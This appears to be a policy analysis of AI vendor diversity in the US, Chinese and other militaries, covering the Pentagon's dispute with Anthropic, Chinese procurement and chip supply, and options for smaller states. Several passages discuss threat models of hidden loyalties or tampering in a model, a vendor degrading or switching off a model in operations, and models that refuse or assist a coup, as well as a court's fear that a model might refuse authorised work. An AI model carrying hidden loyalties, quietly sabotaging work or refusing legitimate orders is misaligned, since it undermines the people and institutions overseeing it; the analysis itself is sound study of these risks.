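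GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, also began with one vendor. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials promised that the other three developers' models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon therefore took more than a year after contracting with four developers to offer models from three of them on its main portal.

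### The dispute over two uses

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

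Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons autonomously, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

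The Pentagon answered that a vendor that restricts lawful uses inserts itself into the chain of command. In a memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He later added that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company for approval when they needed one.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He told the company he had many other vendors, although none had a model ready to replace Claude on the classified networks.

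Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, according to Scientific American. The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*).

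Hegseth's order to contractors could have hurt Anthropic more than the loss of military sales. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which are both Pentagon cloud contractors. If the two companies had obeyed the order literally, a dispute over contract terms could have crippled one of the country's three leading developers.

By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. At most four were American frontier developers, because the United States has only five and the Pentagon had banned one. On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

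### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. Its appeal brief sets out both legal bases (Anthropic 2026).

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Main ruling in 2026 | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
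| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and defence work |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She doubted that officials really considered the company a saboteur. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after he signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

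Lin also relied on technical evidence that the government did not rebut. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model it has already delivered. To alter Claude's behaviour, it would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. Anthropic's restrictions on military use existed only in contracts, so it could not enforce them by technical means.

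The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to how Anthropic might design a model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

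The fear of tampering has some basis, because a developer can alter a model before delivering it. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX could also hide something in their models. Banning Anthropic does not reduce that risk, but using models from several developers limits the damage any one of them could do.

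In April, the Washington court had refused to suspend the label while it heard the case. The court compared "financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison leaves out the harm to the state when its forces lose an independent vendor.

Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Former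 U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling threatens every defence contractor.

### More vendors on similar terms

After depending on Claude, the Pentagon sensibly decided that it wants several models. An official told Vincent that it is building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". With several vendors, someone who secretly controlled one developer would have less power over the armed forces than Anthropic's managers could have had in 2025.

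But the government also showed its remaining vendors what can happen to a company that insists on its own terms. Vendors may agree to uses they would otherwise refuse because they expect to lose their contracts, and any that still refuse may soon be dropped. The vendors that remain may then all be willing to supply what a president wants.

Suppose four vendors each have a 50% chance of supplying a model that refuses to help with an illegal seizure of power. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one model will refuse is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If the government drops the most stubborn vendor, and the other three become so compliant that each has only a 10% chance of supplying such a model, the probability falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Assuming equal shares, the effective number of vendors would fall only from 4 to 3.

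These percentages are invented. The remaining vendors' terms also differ. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after protests. A contract clause that allows all lawful uses does not oblige a company to help with a coup, although the Pentagon would usually decide what is lawful.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents from OpenAI's contract file in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if the final contract omits the clause, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse its requests. If every vendor supplied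 such a model, the models could offer little resistance to an illegal order from the top.

Elon Musk's companies, like Anthropic, have depended on a president's goodwill for their military work. Albon notes that Trump threatened to cancel their contracts during a public quarrel with Musk in 2025. Musk's SpaceX now supplies Grok and carries out most of the Space Force's launches, so another quarrel could cause the armed forces to lose an AI vendor and their main rocket company at the same time.

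### How do the current vendors do on the three tests?

A vendor counts towards a balance only if it is capable, separate from the others and in use.

| Vendor | Capable? | Separate? | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, level with the leader | Own base model, rented computing | Yes, in Maven and GenAI.mil |
| Google | Yes for most roles, but eight points behind the leaders in November | Own base model, chips and cloud, though its cloud also serves OpenAI | Yes, in GenAI.mil and through Palantir |
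| SpaceX | Yes for simpler roles, doubtful in contests such as hacking | Own base model and data centres, with Google as an investor | Yes, in Maven and GenAI.mil |
| Anthropic | Yes, level with OpenAI | Own base model, rented computing | No, the Pentagon has banned it |

The Pentagon also uses Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models, but they are probably too weak to be a counterweight in a contest, since even the best American open-weight model was almost six months behind the frontier when it was released. Meta was not among the four companies that won contracts in July 2025, and its models were not among the three on GenAI.mil in August 2026.

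The three vendors in use each trained their own model, so they are largely independent of one another if the threat is a hidden loyalty in a model. They are less independent if the threat is in the software between the models and their users, because Palantir's Maven connects them to much of the classified work.

Three is also the smallest number of vendors with which the others can outweigh a compromised one, and they can do so only if it doesn't supply half or more of the force. Michael gave no figures for how much the military uses each model, but 정 reports that the military's use of OpenAI's tools has grown. If ChatGPT came to account for more than half of the military's use of these models, OpenAI would outweigh the other two vendors combined.

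The Pentagon has no spare vendor. If one of its three vendors leaves, at least one of the other two will supply half of the force or more. The Pentagon lost one of its four original vendors within eight months. One departure is not enough to estimate a rate, but it is a reason to plan for another.

The quickest way to get a fourth capable vendor is to readmit Anthropic. The company says the supply-chain label has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it is still one of the two leading developers. Its models have already passed the Pentagon's security tests, and Palantir still works with it.

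The models still do such limited work that changing vendors carries little military risk. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil mainly helps with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. One official complained to Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. Changing vendors will be harder once their models direct large numbers of drones.

### Do different forces use different vendors?

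Counterbalancing depends on a second force that does not fail along with the first. Offering several models on one portal does not guarantee this, because every force may choose the same model.

Suppose three equal forces use three vendors. The effective number of vendors is 3 whether each force splits its work equally among all three or uses a different vendor for everything. But if every force uses all three, one compromised vendor can disrupt a third of each force. If each force has its own vendor, a compromised vendor controls all of one force and no part of the other two, which can still resist.

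An advantage of the shared arrangement is that officers can compare the models' answers. A middle option would give each force a main vendor for 70% of its work and use the other two for 15% each. Each vendor would still do a third of the work overall. If one were compromised, it would be running most of one force's work but only 15% of each of the others', and officers in every force could still get a second opinion.

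The available evidence suggests that American forces share AI systems. The services use the same GenAI.mil portal, and every regional command uses Maven. Rozouvan and Barton show an officer from the National Guard Bureau using Maven in February 2026, so the Guard may rely on the same software as the active forces it would have to resist.

Federal police have also had to follow Trump's order. After it was issued, the leaders of the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block access to Anthropic's tools throughout the department, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Secret Service, which protects the president. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, provides an AI platform to other agencies. On the day of the order, it announced that it was suspending Claude on that platform, so one office could remove a vendor from many agencies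 at once.

Intelligence agencies may be a partial exception. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, after the ban. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so Hegseth's label could still end that use. If it continued, there would be some unplanned diversity between forces, because the country's main electronic spying agency would have a leading model that the armed services lacked.

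### What Congress could require

The Pentagon already buys several models, so a law requiring only that would change little. Congress could instead require different main vendors for different forces, and yearly reports on how much each force uses each model. It could begin with the National Guard, since Congress already funds some of the Guard's equipment separately. Congress also controls the Capitol Police, a small force that guards the Capitol, and could choose that force's AI without asking the Pentagon.

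Congress could also make it harder to remove a vendor for disagreeing with the government. The law at issue in California already requires the defence secretary to find that less drastic measures are not reasonably available and to explain the decision to congressional committees. Lin found that Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe what alternatives he had considered. Congress could add a waiting period, require a working replacement before removal, and state that a dispute over contract terms is not by itself a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon would still need a way to suspend a vendor immediately if it found evidence of sabotage.

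Another option is to write limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Every vendor would then sell under the same rules, and companies that care about those limits would have less reason to negotiate their own. Anthropic's restrictions were only written promises, so a law backed by inspections could protect the public better. Its weakness is that the executive branch would have to enforce it against itself.

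Such laws would help most in ordinary times. Some agencies cut off Claude on the day of Trump's order, while Lin's final ruling came six months later. A court case cannot restore a vendor quickly enough to stop a coup, so loyal units would need models that already run on computers they control and that no central office can turn off.

### The verdict in December 2026

The US armed forces could feasibly maintain a balance of several AI vendors, but they do not yet have one. If the government readmits Anthropic, they could draw on four capable American developers with separate models and military experience. Removing Claude from the Pentagon took about eight months, so reconnecting it and giving different forces different main vendors could plausibly take about a year.

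The present arrangement offers moderate protection against an executive who has tampered with one developer's models, as long as no model accounts for half of the use, but little against a president, who can threaten every vendor's contracts and has already removed one vendor from much of the government. The Pentagon will probably still have at least three frontier vendors at the end of 2028, because several strong developers want its business and its officials regret relying on a single vendor. It is unlikely to assign different vendors to different forces unless Congress requires it.

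## Can China keep several AI vendors in its forces?

China has enough AI developers to supply its forces with several separately trained models, and military buyers have asked for at least five model families by name. Using several could protect the Communist Party's leaders from a disloyal general or executive, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the leaders themselves, because they have power over every developer.

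### Seven developers and who pays for them

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank study of the security risks of Chinese AI, lists seven leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also trains large models but is not on the list. The table covers the four Chinese developers that scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index in mid-2026.

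| Developer | Origin and backers | Finances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Listed shopping and cloud group | Other businesses can pay for its Qwen models | 153 |
| Z.ai | Founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 | $105 million revenue in 2025, worth $65 billion in July 2026 | 153 |
| Moonshot | Start-up, with Alibaba among its investors | Raised about $2 billion in 2026 | 151 |
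| DeepSeek | Attached to a hedge fund, now also backed by Tencent and state institutions | Raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026 | 150 |

China's six leading AI firms all earn little by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that together they earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which would put their total at about $2.7 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic now earns as much in about 14 hours as Z.ai did in all of 2025, according to CAISI's revenue figure. The Chinese firms' revenue comes from apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, licences, and extra sales of cloud services and advertising.

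Investors are covering the difference. Reports conflicted on the size of DeepSeek's October funding round (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* later put it at nearly $16 billion and reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. That sum would pay for less than five months of Anthropic's computing.

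The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers sustain heavy losses. The national AI fund has 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) and has already invested in some projects, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). State money also reaches developers outside the leading group. 01.AI, which is not one of CNAS's seven, received hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors in October, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

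State money therefore makes costs less likely to drive developers out, but it also gives those that remain a common shareholder. China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026) reports that state-linked investors provided over 90% of the capital in China's private-equity market in 2022, up from 79% a year earlier. A government with that much influence could also order developers to merge. In 2015 China's government merged the country's two big train makers, which had been undercutting each other abroad.

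Private investment also links some developers. Alibaba owns part of Moonshot, and Tencent has invested in DeepSeek. If CNAS's seven developers each supplied a seventh of the force, the effective number of vendors would be 7. It would fall to about 4.5 if Alibaba could control Moonshot and Tencent could control DeepSeek, although an investment alone does not prove control.

### What the army's tenders show

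Most public evidence about AI purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from its tenders. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. The contracts had 1,560 winners, of which 338 won at least two. Of these repeat winners, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or research institutions in the group did.

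State-owned companies won the larger contracts. Among repeat winners, where the notices gave a price, state-owned companies received $242.9 million (about 63% of the total), companies reporting no state ownership $100.8 million and research institutions $43.4 million. Some of the others probably have hidden ties to the state, as McFaul and colleagues concede.

The number of suppliers is a poor measure of the number of AI models in use, because the study also counted contracts for drones, virtual reality and factory robots. Chinese military AI purchases were already spread across many vendors in 2020, when CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where McFaul and his colleagues work, found 119 contracts with 102 vendors. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024. Most projects had small budgets and often had to finish within three to six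 months. Nobody can train a frontier model with so little money and time, so these projects suit companies that adapt existing models.

Tenders that name a language model are more informative. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters had seen a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and only one naming Alibaba's Qwen. If the forces used the models in that proportion, the effective number of vendors, counted by base model, would have been about 1.2, regardless of how many contractors did the work.

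Later tenders name more models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the records behind the House report:

- In October 2024, a buyer wanted Z.ai's GLM models on a military office network.
- In January 2026, the military sought servers for a command information system that would support both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May 2026, a project required DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models to run on an internal network with no internet connection.
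- In July 2026, a hospital project would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen, while a training facility for hackers specified DeepSeek.

All of these developers release open-weight models, so none of them can cut the army off. But if several contractors adapt DeepSeek's model, the army is as exposed to tampering with that model as it would be with one vendor. The command system and the May project come closer to vendor diversity because they require different base models, although they might still run all the models through one integrator's software.

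None of these records shows how much of the force uses each model. The public notices leave out classified purchases, and a request does not prove that anyone delivered the product or that soldiers use it. Cheung and Lau drew their dozens of documents from a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. The House investigators identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Even less is known about the other armed services. None of these studies reports separately on the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that deals with riots and guards important sites. Cheung and Lau found that the ordinary police, under the Ministry of Public Security, were testing DeepSeek for video surveillance and case analysis but mostly used it to draft documents. The army and the police share at least one group of related suppliers. The speech-recognition company iFlytek played a key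 role in surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet, while iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary whose owners included iFlytek executives, won 20 of the military contracts that McFaul and colleagues studied.

### One leadership over every vendor

Chinese developers compete hard for customers, but the Communist Party has several ways to make any of them cooperate. Company law provides for party organisations inside private firms as well as state-owned ones. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. State investors have taken 1% stakes with a board seat in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. In November 2020, regulators stopped the record stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

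CNAS concludes that the party-state does not tolerate independent centres of power. Yu (2026) uses the milder term "managed pluralism" in *China's Approach to AI*. The two descriptions are compatible, since a government can let companies compete on price and quality while expecting them all to obey on political matters.

This makes additional vendors worth much less as a check on the leadership. Suppose each of seven developers has a 10% chance of refusing to help with an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. If the same pressure makes them all comply or all refuse, the chance stays at 10%. The percentages are invented, but they show why the number of companies is a poor measure of that check.

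An American president can also pressure every vendor, but Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, sued the government and won one of its two cases. A Chinese developer that defied the party's leaders could not expect a court to overrule them.

Several vendors would still be useful to those leaders. If an executive built a secret loyalty into one company's model, or a general gained control of one vendor's systems, the party could use forces that run on other models to stop the plot. Contacts between AI companies and the military could worry a leader. For example, the House investigators have "moderate confidence" that repeated visits to Z.ai's headquarters indicate a channel between the company and a military cyber-intelligence unit, though they don't say what the visitors discussed.

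### Generals, commissars and guards

China already divides its forces and monitors its officers through more than one reporting chain. The army, the People's Armed Police and the ordinary police are separate organisations. Inside the army, a political commissar shares authority with each unit's commander, and discipline inspectors investigate officers for the party.

The People's Armed Police is a weaker counterweight than it looks, because since 2018 it has answered only to the Central Military Commission, the party body that also commands the army. The ordinary police are outside the military chain of command, as De Bruin says a counterweight must be, but they have lighter weapons than the army.

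Separate AI vendors would help most if China assigned them along these divisions. If the same model writes the commander's orders and the commissar's reports, whoever tampers with it can hide a plot from both men. The unit that guards the leaders matters even more. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong's death, the leaders' own guards arrested his widow and three allies, which decided the struggle over who would succeed him. In a similar struggle today, control of the AI those guards use could matter more than control of a much larger force elsewhere. None of the procurement studies reports that Beijing gives different forces different vendors.

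Xi Jinping has reasons to want such protection. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, points out that five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are no longer on it. Lim thinks the purges and the army's enthusiasm for AI are both happening because Xi does not fully trust his commanders.

The army's newspaper repeatedly says that humans will stay in charge. Lim counted 153 of its articles in 2025 that left the final decision to a human commander, up from 45 in 2018. But the commission controls the newspaper, so the articles can't show what officers believe or how they use AI. If AI replaces officers' judgement, Xi will depend less on generals he distrusts and more on the companies that supply the AI, which would give him more reason to use several.

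### Fewer kinds of chip

Huawei is China's national champion in AI chips, and the PLA appears to be moving towards its products. 100 Trust, which won one of the largest PLA contracts that Cheung and Lau describe, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. Reuters could not confirm a wider shift but found demand for Huawei chips among military organisations.

Military buyers still want Nvidia's chips as well. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports on a study of over 3,800 tenders from 2019 to 2025. Army units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 or A800. The records do not show whether the chips arrived. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a military laboratory that requested sixteen H100s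 in May 2025 for research using DeepSeek and Qwen. In November 2026, a commission that advises Congress reported that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia chips because Chinese ones lag behind, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

American export controls and Beijing's preference for domestic technology both push the army towards Huawei. If the army comes to rely on Huawei chips alone, a flaw in them or a malicious update to their software could disable every vendor's models at once. Mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips would avoid that, but it would leave part of the force dependent on a supplier in a rival country.

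### Will scarcity leave fewer developers?

The case for consolidation is simple arithmetic. If Chinese developers together have K chips and each needs M to stay near the frontier, the largest number that can do so is

n = K / M

Suppose China's AI developers together have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and each developer needs 300,000. That is enough for five developers. If the supply doubles every year but the number each developer needs triples, there will be enough for about three developers after one year and two after two years. The government might then decide to give most of the chips to one company.

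The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips could speed this up by cutting developers off from data centres abroad. It would probably hurt start-ups most, since Alibaba and Tencent have large clouds of their own. Moonshot expects slower releases if it loses all overseas computing, The Business Times reported. Slower releases could leave the company in business but too weak to act as a counterweight in a contest.

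Others think scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. In the formula, a better training method lowers M, so more developers can share the same chips. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports on a Stanford analysis that found that Chinese developers were concentrating on models that need less computing, in direct response to export controls. One such design, mixture of experts, uses only part of a model for each piece of text. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) adds that openness helps Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing. If one publishes a good method, the others do not have to discover it themselves.

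The record so far favours this second view. The United States began restricting China's access to top AI chips in 2022, and CNAS still counted seven strong developers in June 2026. Fortune (2026) describes the gap as having closed remarkably over that period. But efficiency may not explain all the progress. The House investigators attribute much of the apparent progress to copying the outputs of American models, and American developers are now making such copying harder. Looser enforcement may also have helped, and the November rule closes one of the remaining gaps in the restrictions.

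Chip shortages therefore seem more likely to slow Chinese developers than to eliminate them soon, especially while the state helps cover their losses. The start-ups are most at risk, but if Moonshot and Z.ai fell behind, China would still have Alibaba and probably DeepSeek, with Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance as possible replacements.

### Many vendors, little independence

China will probably still have at least three developers with their own competitive base models at the end of 2028. That is enough for the others to outweigh one compromised vendor, as long as each vendor equips less than half the force. The army's recent tenders suggest that it could use several models without much difficulty.

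Whether China's seven AI vendors are independent enough depends on whom the state wants protection from. Their models seem separate enough to limit what one disloyal executive could do, although a growing reliance on Huawei would give them a common weakness. Protection from a disloyal general would require the army, the police and the leaders' guards to use different vendors, and there is no public evidence that they do. Seven vendors offer little more protection than one against the party leadership.

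## What can small and middle states do?

Most governments have no frontier developer at home. They can buy from two American vendors, use one American and one Chinese vendor, pay for a domestic developer, run open-weight models on their own computers, or share a developer or computing pool with allies. Buying from two American vendors is the easiest option, but in June 2026 foreign customers found that Washington could restrict both leading developers' newest models in the same month.

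### Two vendors, one government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security teams. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for everyone. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

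The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos four days earlier, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

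AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. The administration had requested the limit but not ordered it. A foreign ministry that divided its work equally between OpenAI and Anthropic would have had an effective number of vendors of 2 against a disloyal executive at one of the companies, but 1 against the US government, which could get both to restrict access.

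The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models kept working and Fable was back after 19 days, but customers had almost no warning. The Pentagon had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off. A foreign army using the ordinary online service does not have that protection.

Armies have already lost other commercial services in wartime. Gupta (2026) recounts in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink near Crimea. In March 2025, Washington suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images for several days. During the 2026 war with Iran, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the region at the White House's request. A second American supplier might have helped in the Starlink case, where the company's owner made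 the decision. It would have helped less with the satellite images, because the government could have made the same demand of both suppliers.

Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", where a supplier slows its answers or quietly substitutes a worse model. A ministry could check for this by asking the same secret test questions every week. That should reveal a general decline, but might miss a model that fails only on maps of one border.

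### Comparing the five options

| Option | Cost | Capability | Exposure to a foreign cut-off | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two American vendors | Low | Highest | High, since Washington can stop both | Good against a company insider, poor against Washington |
| One American, one Chinese | Low to moderate | High | Moderate, since each government can stop one | Good, if the integrators also differ |
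| Domestic developer | Very high | Usually well behind | Low for existing models, high for new chips | One vendor, unless the state funds several |
| Open-weight models on domestic computers | Low | Some months behind the leaders | Very low for downloaded models | Good, if the base models differ |
| Developer or pool shared by allies | High, but divided | Depends on the budget | Low from outsiders, but partners could cut off a member | One vendor, unless the pool trains several models |

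A mix of American and Chinese vendors provides the best protection against a cut-off of online services, but it may be hard to keep. The Emirati company G42 gave up Chinese equipment under American pressure before receiving a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. The American and Chinese governments may also be able to read what a ministry sends to their countries' vendors. The US CLOUD Act can compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad, and Chinese companies have to support their state's intelligence work.

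Sharing a developer would spread the cost. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) describes a pool in which companies commit to buying computing for several years, so that the French developer can build up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030. Armies could make similar commitments, but they would have to agree on who benefits. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that France sought European money for Arcadia, a military command system involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, and was turned down because the project seemed too French.

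### France

France has gone furthest in using a domestic developer. Its armed forces ministry signed a three-year agreement with Mistral in December 2025. The army, navy and air force can use Mistral's models, as can public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)). *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running the Pendragon robotic unit among the uses.

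Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* puts the French defence ministry's 2024 AI budget at €130 million, due to double by the end of the current military spending plan. The ministry has a classified supercomputer, Asgard, and can run Mistral's models on its own premises.

Mistral is small compared with the leading American developers. It trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* reports plans for a data centre with 13,800 newer Nvidia chips. These would provide as much computing power as roughly 35,000 H100s, about 3% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

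Mistral, a domestic developer, protects France from an American cut-off of models, but not of chips. It does not give the armed forces several vendors to choose from. Mistral is also unlikely to restrain a president. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business" (AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026)).

The national police answer to the interior ministry, so France could give them a different model. Government policy may make that harder. Four days after the Fable order, the government announced French AI tools for all civil servants and a ban on using services such as ChatGPT (Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*).

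Singapore also buys from Mistral. AFP reports that the company has a contract with Singapore's armed forces, and TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026) describes its work with the agency that develops technology for the country's police and other home-security services. If the armed forces and the police come to rely on the same base model, an insider at Mistral could compromise both.

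### South Korea

South Korea has paid several domestic teams to compete. Its science ministry began in August 2025 with five teams and about 200 billion won ($136 million) of support, according to The Korea Times (2025). That sum would pay for about 30 hours of Anthropic's computing at its autumn 2026 spending rate.

The ministry checks where the models come from. Naver Cloud passed the performance tests in the first review but was eliminated for insufficient independence (Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review*). It had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. A defence ministry could use a similar test to avoid counting developers of derivative models as separate vendors.

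In August 2026, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research advanced to the next stage. They will share 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips (Asia Business Daily, *Government*, 2026). Motif Technologies was narrowly eliminated, even though its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of the four (Han and Kim, 2026). OpenAI's leading model had scored 60 in April. The ministry is considering a major restructuring because the gap to the frontier is so large (Money Today, 2026).

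A contest that keeps eliminating teams can produce a stronger national champion, but it leaves fewer vendors. For a domestic balance, South Korea would do better to keep three adequate teams than to give all its AI chips to one. The contest is also a civilian programme, so its results do not show which models the army or police use.

### The United Arab Emirates and Ethiopia

The United Arab Emirates has money and its own models but depends on American chips. A government institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. K2 Think, a 2025 model from another Abu Dhabi institution, was originally built on Qwen.

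In November 2025, the American government allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, more than twice as many as Mistral's planned data centre will have. Future purchases depend on further American approval. Data centres on a state's own soil can also be attacked. Gupta reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in the Emirates and Bahrain in 2026.

The Emirates have disclosed little about which language models their forces use. The state-owned arms maker EDGE formed a drone joint venture with Anduril in 2025, and the government agreed to buy 50 Omen aircraft. Anduril could therefore become an important supplier of both machines and software.

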